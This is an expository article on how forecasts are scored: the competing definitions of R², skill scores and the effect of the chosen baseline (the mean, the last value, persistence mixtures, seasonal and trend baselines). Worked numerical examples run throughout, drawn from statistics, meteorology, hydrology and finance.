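Tarald Kvålseth's 1985 paper *Cautionary Note about R²* lists eight formulas called R² and proposes a ninth. Six of the eight agree for a least-squares line with an intercept. The other two measure deviations from zero instead of from the mean. If an analyst drops the intercept, forcing the line through zero, the six no longer all agree. *Pitfalls of R2*, a guide to the kvr2 software package, which is based on the paper, shows this with two small datasets. In the first, which is Kvålseth's own, the outcomes are nearly proportional to the predictor. In the second,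 the outcomes fall from 180 to 145 as the predictor rises from 110 to 200, so a line through zero slopes up instead of down.

| Formula | Kvålseth's data | Falling data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − squared errors / squared deviations of outcomes from their mean | 0.978 | −8.22 |
| Squared deviations of forecasts from the outcomes' mean / squared deviations of outcomes from their mean | 1.084 | 4.39 |
| Squared correlation of forecasts and outcomes | 0.981 | 0.898 |
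| 1 − squared errors / squared outcomes | 0.996 | 0.930 |

On the falling data, the line forecasts about 108 where the outcome was 180 and about 197 where it was 145. Only the first formula shows how poor these forecasts are. The third discards the sign of the correlation, and the fourth compares the forecast with always forecasting zero, which is even less accurate for outcomes around 160. Kvålseth recommended the first formula, which is the definition of R² used here, because it cannot exceed 1 and can be clearly interpreted as a reduction in error. His ninth formula replaces the sums of squares with medians of absolute errors to limit the influence of extreme cases.

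Statistical software uses several of these formulas under the same label. According to the R Project's help text, the programming language R switches between them automatically in its regression summaries, comparing the errors with deviations from the mean if the equation has an intercept and with deviations from zero if it doesn't. On the falling data it would print 0.930. Excel users have met the same problem. In *Same XY scatter but different R square* (2021), a thread on Microsoft's forum, a user reports that a trend line through zero had an R² of 0.9886 on one computer and 0.9945 on others, for the same data.

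A zero baseline can be sensible when an analyst chooses it deliberately. Minimize Regret's *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* (2025) notes that the trading firm Jane Street defines R² with a zero baseline for forecasts of financial returns, where a forecast of zero is hard to beat.

Excel also has an RSQ function, which returns the squared correlation, as Microsoft's *RSQ function* explains. The R package yardstick offers both measures and calls both the coefficient of determination: rsq is the squared correlation, and rsq_trad is one minus the error ratio. An example in Kuhn's *rsq_trad*, the package's help page, randomly shuffles a set of chemical solubility predictions. For the shuffled predictions, rsq is 0.002 and rsq_trad is −1.01. A value near −1 is expected because shuffled forecasts have the right mean and are unrelated to the outcomes, so their MSE is the variance of the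 forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes, or about twice the variance of the outcomes. The help page describes both functions as measures of correlation and not of accuracy, which is wrong for rsq_trad because it is the MSE on another scale.

Research fields also use different names for these measures. Legates and McCabe write R² for the squared correlation and call one minus the error ratio the *coefficient of efficiency*, a name hydrologists have used since Nash and Sutcliffe introduced the measure to them in 1970. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) calls the same measure Q² to distinguish it from r². *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) uses "R-squared" for the squared correlation on test data. If a report gives an R² on new data without the formula, a negative value must be one minus an error ratio, but a positive value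 could be either measure.

### R² rises with the spread of the outcomes

Doubling each outcome's distance from the mean changes the five outcomes to 14, 22, 10, 18 and 6. With the same errors as before, Forecast A's forecasts become 13, 21, 11, 17 and 8. MAE is still 1.2 and RMSE is still 1.26, but the variance of the outcomes rises from 8 to 32, so R² rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and r² from 0.90 to 0.98.

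R² depends on how much the observations vary, so comparing it between places or periods is risky. Suppose a temperature forecast has an RMSE of 2°C in two cities. In a tropical city, where the standard deviation of daily temperature is 2.5°C, R² is 1 − 4/6.25 = 0.36. In a continental city, where it is 10°C, R² is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. Yet someone planning to go outdoors can rely on the two forecasts equally. Dividing by the variance solves the problem of mixed units when averaging MSE across different quantities, but it introduces this dependence on spread. Trends and pooled groups also widen the spread, which raises R² for a given RMSE.

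Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 10* gives the formula for a case in which the straight-line model is exactly right. If the outcome is a constant plus b times x plus random noise, then with enough data R² approaches

b² × var(x) / (b² × var(x) + variance of the noise)

A correct model will have a low R² when x covers a narrow range or the noise is large. *Is R-squared Useless?*, from the University of Virginia Library, gives a demonstration in which the true relation is 2 + 1.2x, with x running from 1 to 10. Although the model is correct throughout, by the formula R² should fall from about 0.98 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 to about 0.02 when the standard deviation is 20.

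A wrong model can also have a high R². If the outcome is exactly x², a straight line fitted to x = 1, 2, ..., 10 has an R² of 0.95. That line, −22 + 11x, forecasts 198 at x = 20, where the outcome is 400.

### One extreme point can create a high correlation

Suppose four forecasts are 10, 10, 12 and 12, and the outcomes are 10, 12, 10 and 12. Their correlation is exactly zero. Now add a fifth occasion on which the forecast is 30 and the outcome is 60:

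| | r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First four occasions | 0 | −1 |
| With a fifth, forecast 30 and outcome 60 | 0.992 | 0.53 |
| With a fifth, forecast 30 and outcome 30 | 0.986 | 0.97 |

The fifth occasion alone has produced an almost perfect correlation, even though its forecast was only half the outcome. If the outcome had been 30, matching the forecast exactly, r would have been slightly lower. The miss does lower R², but R² has still risen a long way from −1, because the extreme outcome greatly increased the variance by which the squared error is divided.

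Legates and McCabe note that a river or climate model that follows the extreme events gets a high squared correlation, which can hide how it performs the rest of the time. As with RMSE, this emphasis on extremes may suit someone who needs flood warnings, but predicting one flood correctly is weak evidence that the next warning will be right.

A common remedy is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which replaces each value with its rank before computing r. In the example with the fifth occasion included, it is 0.56 for either outcome. ODP-Bench adopted it as its main measure after finding cases where a few outliers had made the squared correlation high. It is even less sensitive to the size of errors than r is, because it doesn't change when the forecasts change but keep the same order.

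Plotting forecasts against outcomes reveals most of these problems at once. In *R²*, a note for earth scientists, Martin recommends making this plot whatever the measure, and refers readers to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that all have a correlation of about 0.82. In one, the points scatter loosely around a straight line, and in another they follow a smooth curve. In a third, ten of the eleven points have the same x value, and the remaining point creates the entire correlation.

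### What "variance explained" means

An R² of 0.80 is often reported as "the forecast explains 80% of the variance". This means that the mean squared error is 80% smaller than if the forecast had always been the mean of the outcomes. It does not mean that 80% of the forecasts were right, since Forecast A has an R² of 0.80 and was wrong on all five occasions.

The percentage reduction in squared error also overstates the improvement a user would notice. The RMSE is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the outcomes. For A, this factor is √0.20 = 0.45, so the typical error is 55% smaller, although the mean squared error is 80% smaller. Even a correctly scaled forecast with a correlation of 0.5, which many fields would consider strong, has an R² of 0.25 and reduces the typical error by only 13%.

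B's R² of −4.5 cannot be the share of variance it explains, because a share cannot be negative. R² can be read as a share only when the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. The proof needed zero covariance between errors and forecasts for this step.

"Explained" also suggests a cause, as does Microsoft's help page, which describes the squared correlation as the proportion of the variance in y "attributable to" the variance in x. But r is the same when x and y are swapped. If Forecast A accounts for 90% of the variance in the outcomes in this sense, then the outcomes also account for 90% of the variance in Forecast A, and the squared correlation is no reason to prefer either interpretation. A falling barometer helps to predict storms but does not cause them. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, finds the confusion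 widespread in scientific uses of machine learning, where researchers build a model to predict well and then interpret its workings as an account of the phenomenon.

Even without any claim about causes, "variance explained" can refer to two different quantities. Tipton estimates that the 1,821 smartphone measures account for about 22% of the variance in sociability in the population, which is roughly the R² an ideal equation would achieve. This estimate describes the relationship between phone use and sociability, so it would stay the same in a larger study. The ridge equation fitted to the 620 people has an out-of-sample R² of 0.088, which measures the accuracy of one set of predictions and should rise with a larger sample.

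## How a skill score is built

R² is the fraction by which a forecast reduces squared error compared with always predicting the mean of the outcomes. The same calculation works with other scores and baselines, and many measures that different fields call skill, efficiency or relative accuracy are versions of it.

### The general formula

Take the scores of a forecast and a baseline on the same outcomes, along with the score that a perfect forecast would get. The perfect score minus the baseline's score is the most that any forecast could gain over the baseline. A skill score is the forecast's actual gain divided by this maximum:

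skill = (forecast score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

The formula works whether high scores or low scores are good, because switching direction changes the sign of both differences. Finley was right on 2,708 of his 2,803 occasions, a constant forecast of "no tornado" was right on 2,752, and a perfect forecaster would have been right on all of them. Against the constant forecast, his skill was

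(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51 = −0.86

Doolittle's figure of 0.355 comes from the same formula with a random forecaster as the baseline. The JWGFVR guide lists that version as the Heidke skill score.

When the score is an error measure such as MSE, RMSE or MAE, a perfect forecast scores zero and the formula becomes simpler:

skill = (forecast error − baseline error) / (0 − baseline error) = 1 − forecast error / baseline error

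Using MSE, Forecast A's skill score against the constant 14 is 1 − 1.6/8 = 0.80, which is A's R². Counting Finley's mistakes instead of his successes gives 1 − 95/51, again −0.86.

### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

A skill of 1 means that the forecast was exactly right every time. A skill of 0 means that its average error equalled the baseline's, although the forecasts may differ greatly from the baseline. For example, forecast B with 6 subtracted ranges from 6 to 22, but its MSE of 8 gives it a skill of 0 against the constant 14.

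A negative skill score means that the forecast's average error was larger than the baseline's. Skill has no lower limit unless the underlying score has a worst possible value, because the baseline's error on a given set of outcomes is fixed, while a forecast can be wrong by any amount. Against a baseline MSE of 8, a forecast with an MSE of 80 has a skill of −9, and one with an MSE of 800 has a skill of −99. The proportion of correct forecasts does have a worst value, zero. Getting all 2,803 of Finley's occasions wrong would therefore give the lowest possible skill against the constant forecast, −2,752/51, or about −54.

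The scale is therefore lopsided. A forecast with half the baseline's error has a skill of 0.5, but one with twice the baseline's error has a skill of −1. If A is the baseline instead of the constant 14, the constant's skill is 1 − 8/1.6 = −4.

Equal steps along the scale also represent unequal improvements. The straight line fitted to A has an MSE of 0.8 and a skill of 0.90, only 0.10 higher than A's own, but it has halved A's MSE. A rise from 0 to 0.10 would have removed only a tenth of the error. To find the skill of one forecast relative to another when both have been scored against the same baseline, divide what each falls short of 1 by:

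1 − (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50

If the baseline makes no errors, the formula divides by zero and skill is undefined. This can happen with the last-value baseline when a product sells nothing for weeks.

### The same formula under several names

| Measure | Error | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| R² | MSE | Mean of the outcomes |
| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, E (hydrology) | MSE | Mean of the outcomes |
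| Reduction of variance (meteorology) | MSE | Usually the average or last-value baseline |
| Out-of-sample R² (finance) | MSE | Average of past returns at the time of the forecast |
| Root-mean-square skill score (climate forecasting) | RMSE | Average or last-value baseline |
| E1 (hydrology) | MAE | Mean of the outcomes |
| Heidke skill score | Share of forecasts that are wrong | Random forecasts |

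The Brier skill score applies the formula to probability forecasts.

Legates and McCabe proposed E1 as an alternative to E because squaring gives large errors so much weight. They compared the two scores on three methods of estimating potential evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants would give off with an unlimited supply. The monthly values, for Baton Rouge, Louisiana, from 1981 to 1983, averaged 94 mm.

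| Method | r | MAE (mm) | RMSE (mm) | E | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Bavel | 0.93 | 11 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Jensen–Haise | 0.93 | 20 | 25 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Thornthwaite | 0.81 | 34 | 40 | −0.30 | −0.14 |

The correlation does not distinguish the van Bavel method from Jensen–Haise, even though Jensen–Haise's errors are nearly twice as large. It is also fairly high for the Thornthwaite method, which did worse than using 94 mm for every month. E and E1 both rank the methods correctly. E1 is more conservative than E, as Legates and McCabe describe it, only when the scores are positive. For Thornthwaite, E1 is higher than E because squaring a ratio moves it further from 1. The method's MAE was 1.14 times the baseline's, and 1.14² is 1.30, which matches its MSE ratio.

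Unlike E, E1 can be positive for a constant forecast, because its baseline is the mean but the constant with the lowest MAE is the median. If three repairs take 1, 2 and 9 days, always forecasting the median has an E1 of 1 − 2.67/3.33 = 0.20, even though this forecast does not distinguish short repairs from long ones. With skewed outcomes, a small positive E1 may show only that the forecasts were closer to the median than the mean was. Using the median as the baseline for absolute errors avoids this.

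In finance, the baseline changes with every forecast. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tested whether variables such as dividend yields and interest rates could have helped investors forecast the US stock market. For each month they fitted an equation to data ending the month before, and compared its forecast with the average return from 1871 to that same month:

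out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(return − equation's forecast)² / Σ(return − past average)²

Good scores on this measure are much smaller than in other fields. Campbell and Thompson improved the equations by ruling out forecasts and coefficients that made no economic sense, such as a forecast that shares would return less than safe assets. Seven of their variables then scored at least 0.02 on annual returns. They calculate that forecasts with even very small scores could substantially improve an investor's results.

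A negative score can also mislead in the finance version. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, examined 46 published predictors of the stock market and found that slightly more than half had a negative out-of-sample R². They argue that many of these predictors still contained information. In a simple model of returns, the expected score is the R² the forecasting equation would have if its true coefficients were known, minus 1/n, where n is the number of months used to estimate them. With 500 months, this penalty is 0.20 percentage points. Guo and Wachter put the typical predictor's true R² at about 0.14%, so its expected score is about −0.06%.

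They then tested the predictors without forecasting returns. They simulated an investor who bought or sold the market depending on whether a predictor was above or below its past average, choosing the direction of each trade by what had worked before. On average, these trades earned significantly more than their market exposure could explain, although the advantage was no longer statistically significant after the predictors had been published. The negative scores were still an accurate measure of the forecasts, because an investor who needed an estimate of next month's return would have done better with the past average than with most of the equations.

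Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, complains that seasonal climate forecasters often call a forecast skilful for being better than a baseline without asking "But better in what respect?" He warns that negative skill scores can lead them to reject forecasts that correctly indicate whether a season will be wetter or drier than usual but are overconfident.

### Theil's U and MASE

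Some measures stop at the ratio and don't subtract it from 1, so lower values are better. *Theil's U*, in the version that the economist Henri Theil published in 1966, is the forecast's RMSE divided by the RMSE of the last-value baseline. A U of 0.8 means that the forecast's RMSE was 20% lower. This is a skill of 0.20 by RMSE and, because 0.8² is 0.64, a skill of 0.36 by MSE. A U above 1 means that the forecast lost to the baseline. (An earlier statistic of Theil's, also called U, has a different divisor and cannot be converted in this way.)

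Like Theil's U, the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) compares forecasts with the last-value baseline, but it measures the baseline's error over the training period. It is the MAE of the forecasts divided by the MAE of the baseline's one-step-ahead forecasts in that period. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, recommended it for products that sell only occasionally, because their many periods with no sales can make older measures infinite or undefined. The training period usually contains enough changes to give a usable divisor, even when there are only one or two forecasts to score.

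The drawback is that the two errors come from different periods. Suppose weekly sales during the training period were 20, 30, 20, 30 and 20. The last-value baseline was wrong by 10 each time, so the divisor is 10. Sales then settle down:

| Week | Sales | Forecast | Error | Last-value baseline | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 25 | 4 | 20 | −1 |
| 2 | 22 | 25 | 3 | 21 | −1 |
| 3 | 23 | 25 | 2 | 22 | −1 |
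| 4 | 24 | 25 | 1 | 23 | −1 |

The forecast's MASE is only 0.25, even though it was less accurate than the baseline over the same four weeks. Its MAE was 2.5 and the baseline's was 1, so its skill was 1 − 2.5/1 = −1.5. The documentation for mlr3forecast, a forecasting package for the programming language R, gives the MASE formula with its training-period divisor and then states that values below one mean the forecast is better than the naive baseline, which is false in this example.

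The opposite mistake is to assume that a forecast made several steps ahead lost to the baseline because its MASE is above 1. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* applies MASE to a large forecasting competition and explains that a value of 2 means errors about twice as large as the baseline's one-step errors in training. But if a series moves by independent, normally distributed steps, the last-value baseline's average absolute error four steps ahead is also twice its one-step error, so a four-step forecast with a MASE of 1.5 would have beaten it.

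Dividing the forecast's MASE by the baseline's MASE on the same test period solves both problems, because the training-period divisor cancels. In the sales example, the forecast's MASE is 0.25 and the baseline's is 0.10, so the correct skill is 1 − 0.25/0.10 = −1.5.

### One forecast, three skill scores

Forecast A has three different skills against the same constant forecast of 14:

| Error measure | Forecast A | Always 14 | Skill |
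|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 1.6 | 8 | 0.80 |
| RMSE | 1.26 | 2.83 | 0.55 |
| MAE | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 |

The skills by MSE and RMSE contain the same information, because one error ratio is the square of the other:

RMSE skill = 1 − √(1 − MSE skill)

MSE skill = 1 − (1 − RMSE skill)²

| Skill by MSE | Skill by RMSE |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −0.41 |
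| −4.5 | −1.35 |

When skill is close to zero, a skill score computed from MSE is about twice the score computed from RMSE. Training slides from ICTP, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, define the root-mean-square skill score with RMSE, while the reduction of variance uses MSE. Suppose one team reports a 36% improvement in MSE over a baseline, and another reports a 25% improvement in RMSE over the same baseline on the same outcomes. The second team has the better forecast, because a 36% improvement in MSE is only a 20% improvement in RMSE.

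There is no such conversion for MAE, because the answer depends on how the errors are distributed. Here are three sets of errors that a forecaster might make on the five outcomes, scored against the constant 14:

| Size of errors | Skill by MSE | Skill by RMSE | Skill by MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on all five occasions | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 6 once, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 8 once, otherwise 0 | −0.60 | −0.26 | 0.33 |

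The forecaster who makes a single error of 8 has a lower MAE than the baseline but a higher MSE. Wheatcroft (2019) warns in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that skill scores built on different measures cannot be compared directly, even though they share a scale. A percentage improvement therefore means little unless readers know both the error measure and the baseline.

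### Wheatcroft's objections

Wheatcroft goes further and argues against using skill scores in most cases. He shows that they are biased in small samples and makes two objections to how people interpret them.

A perfect score is often out of reach. Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from unpredictable disturbances. The best possible forecast then has an MSE of 60 and a skill of 0.40 against the outcomes' mean. A forecast with an MSE of 64 has a skill of only 0.36, but it has achieved (100 − 64)/(100 − 60), or 90%, of the possible improvement.

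Wheatcroft argues that even a flawless model could not predict the weather exactly every time, because measurements of today's weather contain errors and the atmosphere magnifies them. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, an article about business forecasting, similarly argues that demand forecasters can in principle avoid bias, but not the error that comes from randomness in the data. Wheatcroft would prefer to replace the perfect score in the formula with the score of the best forecast possible given the available measurements, though he adds that nobody ever knows that score.

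Researchers can sometimes make a rough estimate of the ceiling, the highest score a forecast can be expected to reach. Tipton estimates that smartphone data account for about 22% of the variance in sociability, so her ridge equation's out-of-sample R² of 0.088 is about 40% of the ceiling. For stock returns, the ceiling is so low that a scale ending at 1 is almost useless for judging how good a forecast is. A predictor with a true R² of 0.0014 (0.14%) cannot be expected to score higher than that, however well an analyst uses it.

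This objection rules out reading the score as the share of the achievable improvement, but not as the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removed. The forecast with a skill of 0.36 removed 36% of the baseline's MSE, whether or not any forecast could have removed all of it. The ceiling also doesn't affect the ranking of forecasts scored on the same outcomes.

Wheatcroft's other objection is that the ratio discards the units. He accepts that a fall in MAE from 4 to 3 can naturally be described as a 25% reduction in the average distance between forecasts and outcomes. But a fall from 400 to 300 gets the same score, and so does one from 0.04 to 0.03, which might be too small to notice. He finds a 25% reduction in MSE even harder to interpret, although converting it to RMSE helps by showing that the typical error is 13% smaller. He suggests subtracting the baseline's score from the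 forecast's instead.

The ratio is useful because it allows comparison across problems. A 50-megawatt reduction in the error of an electricity forecast and a half-degree reduction in the error of a temperature forecast have no common scale. The difference that Wheatcroft prefers also changes when the data are converted from dollars to pounds, so it fails the test Chatfield set for comparisons across series. The ratio passes because its units cancel. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* found RMSE unreliable for such comparisons and recommends relative errors instead. Wheatcroft favours raw scores only "in the absence of better motivation", and comparing methods across many series provides one. The difference works across problems in one case, when probability forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, because it is then in bits of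 information whatever the subject.

Wheatcroft's argument holds for someone acting on forecasts of a single quantity. In the example of the tropical and continental cities, a resident deciding whether to take a coat needs the RMSE of 2°C, not the R². The ratio is more useful for comparing forecasting methods over hundreds of products or rivers, provided that the baseline is a fair comparison in each case.

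Legates and McCabe recommend reporting at least one relative measure and one error in the original units, along with the means and standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes. If a report gives a skill score and the baseline's error, readers can calculate the forecast's error by multiplying the baseline's error by (1 − skill). In Baton Rouge, the constant forecast had an MAE of about 30 mm a month, so the van Bavel method's E1 of 0.64 corresponds to an average error of 0.36 × 30, or about 11 mm a month.

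## How the choice of baseline changes the score

A skill score is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the baseline's, so a worse baseline raises the score of every forecast. Forecast A, with an MSE of 1.6, has a skill of 0.80 against the mean of the five outcomes. Suppose the outcomes before these five averaged 16, and the latest of them was also 16. The average baseline then forecasts 16 every time, and the last-value baseline forecasts 16, 14, 18, 12 and 16.

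| Baseline | Baseline's MSE | Skill of A | Skill of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five outcomes, 14 | 8 | 0.80 | −0.33 |
| Past average, 16 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Last value | 21.6 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The last-value baseline does badly here because the outcomes zigzag, with high values followed by low ones.

A scores higher than C in every row because A has the lower MSE and each row divides both MSEs by the same number. The choice of baseline therefore can't affect which of two forecasts of the same outcomes scores higher, but it can change whether a forecast appears to have any skill. C does worse than the constant 14 but better than the other two baselines.

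### A mean known only afterwards

The constant 14 is the mean of the observed values, which is known only afterwards, and it has the lowest MSE of any constant. Any other constant's MSE is higher by its squared distance from 14, so the past average of 16 has an MSE of 8 + 4 = 12. A forecast's R² can therefore never be higher than its skill against a past average fixed in advance.

Using the outcomes' own mean as the baseline, as R² does, lowers the baseline's error most when there are few outcomes. Suppose n outcomes are independent draws from a process with variance σ². Because their mean is calculated from the outcomes themselves, its expected MSE is only (n − 1)/n × σ². An average of m earlier outcomes has an expected MSE of (1 + 1/m) × σ², where the σ²/m comes from error in estimating the true mean. With five outcomes to forecast and ten earlier ones to average, the expected MSEs are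 0.8σ² and 1.1σ². A forecaster who knew the true mean and always forecast it would have an expected MSE of σ². Going by these expected values, that forecaster's R² would be 1 − 1/0.8 = −0.25, but the skill score against the past average would be 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09.

*Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which forecasts quarterly investment series, uses the mean of only the four outcomes in the test year as each series' baseline. It reports that one model's R² exceeds another's by 0.047 with this baseline and by 0.067 with the training-period mean. The same improvement in the forecasts should give a smaller gain with the training-period mean, because that mean's squared error in the test year cannot be smaller than that of the test year's own mean. The two figures must therefore differ in something besides the choice of mean.

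If the process is stable, choosing the training mean or the test mean as the baseline makes little difference over a long test period. But if the level of the process has shifted since the training period, the training mean's mean squared error includes the squared difference between the two means, and a longer test period doesn't remove it.

### The average, the last value and their mixture

We can calculate the errors of the usual baselines in advance if the series is stable, meaning its mean μ and variance σ² do not change over time. Let ρ be the *lag correlation*, the correlation between each outcome and the one before it, and suppose the forecaster knows μ.

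The average baseline always forecasts μ, so its expected squared error is σ².

The last-value baseline's error is the difference between two successive outcomes. Its expected square is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance:

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

A third baseline mixes the two, giving a weight k to the last value and 1 − k to the average. Its forecast is μ + k × (last value − μ), and its expected squared error is

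(1 + k² − 2kρ)σ²

This is the formula that showed why smooth weather forecasts score well. It is lowest when k = ρ, so the best mixture has an error of (1 − ρ²)σ².

The last value beats the average when 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which means when ρ is above 0.5. The table gives each baseline's MSE as a multiple of σ²:

| Lag correlation | Average | Last value | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
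| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0975 |

Suppose ρ = 0.8, the long-run mean is 50 and the latest value is 60. The average baseline then forecasts 50, the last-value baseline forecasts 60, and the best mixture of the two forecasts 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58. A forecast with an MSE of 0.30σ² has a skill of 0.70 against the average, 0.25 against the last value and 0.17 against the mixture. A forecast with an MSE of 0.45σ² still has a skill of 0.55 against the average, but it is less accurate than the last-value baseline.

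The best baseline also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, because outcomes further apart are usually less correlated. If the correlation is 0.8 at one step and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, it is 0.64 at two steps, 0.51 at three and 0.41 at four. The last value beats the average up to three steps ahead and loses from the fourth. A forecast can then appear to become more skilful at longer range while its errors grow:

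| | One step ahead | Four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast's MSE | 0.30σ² | 0.70σ² |
| Skill against the last value | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Skill against the best mixture | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The apparent rise in skill comes entirely from the last value going stale.

Meteorologists call the mixture of climatology and persistence CLIPER. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built one for El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. They combined the latest conditions, the recent month-to-month trend and the long-run average, choosing these inputs so that nobody would mistake the scheme for a physical model.

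Mayer and Yang describe the mixture as the standard baseline for skill scores in solar forecasting. They point out that it equals the last-value forecast after a least-squares linear correction, so its RMSE depends only on the lag correlation and the standard deviation of the outcomes. They also warn that weights chosen to minimize squared error give the wrong baseline for an MAE skill score, which needs the mixture with the lowest MAE.

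### The case for the strongest simple baseline

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, says it is generally agreed that the baseline should be whichever naive method gives the most accurate forecasts. The best mixture of the average and the last value is more accurate than either alone, so it should replace both. Meteorologists had known this for about thirty years, and Murphy was surprised at how little it had affected practice. He expected that using the mixture as the baseline would lower the skill scores of many kinds of operational weather forecast.

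How much they would fall depends on ρ. The mixture's advantage over the better of the other two baselines is greatest at ρ = 0.5, where its MSE is 25% lower. Its MSE is 10% lower at ρ = 0.8 and only 2.5% lower at ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 0.5, a forecast with 20% less squared error than the average baseline has an MSE of 0.80σ², compared with 0.75σ² for the mixture. Its skill score is 0.20 against the average baseline and −0.07 against the mixture.

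The main argument for a strong baseline is that it takes almost no effort to run. If a forecasting system can't beat it, the system's data and computing have added no accuracy beyond what a few lines of arithmetic would provide. For example, Google Flu Trends (discussed in a later section), which estimated flu levels from web searches, was less accurate than simple projections from official counts. Using the mixture also removes the arbitrary choice between the average and the last value, because it equals the average when ρ is zero and approaches the last value as ρ nears 1. The same formula can therefore serve for places and forecast ranges that would otherwise need different baselines.

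The strongest baseline must still be one that a forecaster could have used at the time. A baseline has the benefit of hindsight if it is the mean of the test outcomes, if it was chosen from several because it was the most accurate on those outcomes, or if it is a mixture whose μ and ρ come from the test period. Estimating μ and ρ from earlier data is fairer, but a short record can give such a poor estimate of ρ that the mixture is less accurate than one of its components.

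A weaker baseline can also be the right one for a particular decision. If a reservoir manager has always planned on the average inflow, the skill against that average measures how much better the new forecasts are than her current practice. She can't conclude from it that she needs the new forecasts, because the mixture might serve her just as well.

### Seasonal baselines

In a city with cold winters and hot summers, someone who knows only the date can forecast the temperature much better than someone who always gives the annual mean. Suppose the normal temperature for each month follows a smooth yearly cycle that ranges from 10°C below the annual mean to 10°C above it. The cycle then has a variance of 50. If individual months depart from normal by independent amounts with a variance of 4, the total variance is 54.

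A *seasonal average* baseline forecasts the long-run average for the month in question. A *seasonal last-value* baseline (often called seasonal naive) forecasts the figure from the same month a year earlier. Here is how a forecast with an MSE of 3 scores against these and the ordinary baselines:

| Baseline | Baseline's MSE | Skill of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mean | 54 | 0.94 |
| Last month's value | 21.4 | 0.86 |
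| Same month last year | 8 | 0.63 |
| Average for that month | 4 | 0.25 |

All four scores are correct, but the first mostly credits the forecaster with knowing that July is warmer than January. The seasonal average is the strongest baseline in this example because its error is only this year's departure from normal, while the error of last year's figure combines the departures of both years. When the normal level is drifting, last year's figure can be the stronger baseline.

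*Skill Score Explanation*, from the US government's Climate Prediction Center, says that the usual baseline is the 30-year average of the quantity being forecast. For a forecast of winter temperature, this has to be the average of past winters, because a forecast could beat a year-round average just by predicting that winter will be colder than the rest of the year.

### How a trend inflates R²

Consider a quantity that rises by 10 a year for ten years, from 10 to 100, with added noise that has a variance of 25 and is unrelated to the trend. The trend values alone have a variance of 825, so the outcomes have a variance of about 850. Someone who knows the true trend line and forecasts it every year has an MSE of 25 and an R² of

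1 − 25/850 = 0.97

These forecasts contain no information about which years will fall above or below the trend line. Their skill is zero against a baseline that also follows that line.

Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Baseline's MSE (approximate) | Skill of the true trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten years before the test | 10,850 | 0.998 |
| Mean of the ten outcomes | 850 | 0.97 |
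| Last value | 150 | 0.83 |
| Line fitted to the latest ten years and extended by one | 36.7 | 0.32 |
| True trend line | 25 | 0 |

The past average is the worst of the five baselines because the series has since moved far from it. Using it therefore gives the forecast the highest score in the table, even though a baseline that uses only information available at the time is usually fairer. The last value has an MSE of 150, of which 100 comes from always being a year behind the trend and 50 from noise in two separate years. Even so, repeating last year's figure gives an R² of 1 − 150/850 = 0.82.

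The fourth baseline is the one a careful analyst could have used. Each year, it fits a straight line to the ten most recent outcomes and extends it to the next year. Errors in the estimated level and slope raise its expected MSE from 25 to 36.7, so a forecaster who knows the true line has some skill against it. One weakness of this kind of baseline is that its forecasts keep rising for a while after the trend has stopped.

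A trend also makes real improvements look small in R². A forecaster who can predict half of the noise variance halves the MSE to 12.5. R² rises only from 0.97 to 0.985, while the skill against the trend line rises from 0 to 0.50.

Barnston et al. (2010) assessed seasonal climate forecasts issued by the International Research Institute for Climate and Society and found more skill for temperature than for rainfall. This was partly because the forecasters had correctly raised the probability of above-normal temperatures to reflect warming trends. Above-normal temperatures still occurred more often than forecast, so the increase was too small.

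Whether this should count as skill depends on what readers want to know. A farmer who planned around the old average gained from learning that warm seasons were now more likely. Someone asking whether the forecasters could predict how one year would differ from the next would need a baseline that already included the warming.

### Pooling different groups

Pooling forecasts from several places has the same effect as a trend. Let two sites have average outcomes of 0 and 20, with a variance of 4 at each, and let both supply the same number of outcomes. The overall mean is 10. Each site's mean is 10 away from it, which adds 100 to the variance and makes it 104. A forecaster who knows only each site's mean, and gives it every time, has an MSE of 4 and an R² of

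1 − 4/104 = 0.96

At each site, the same forecasts have a skill of zero. Forecasts with twice that squared error are much less accurate than the local average at both sites, with a skill of −1, but their pooled R² is 0.92.

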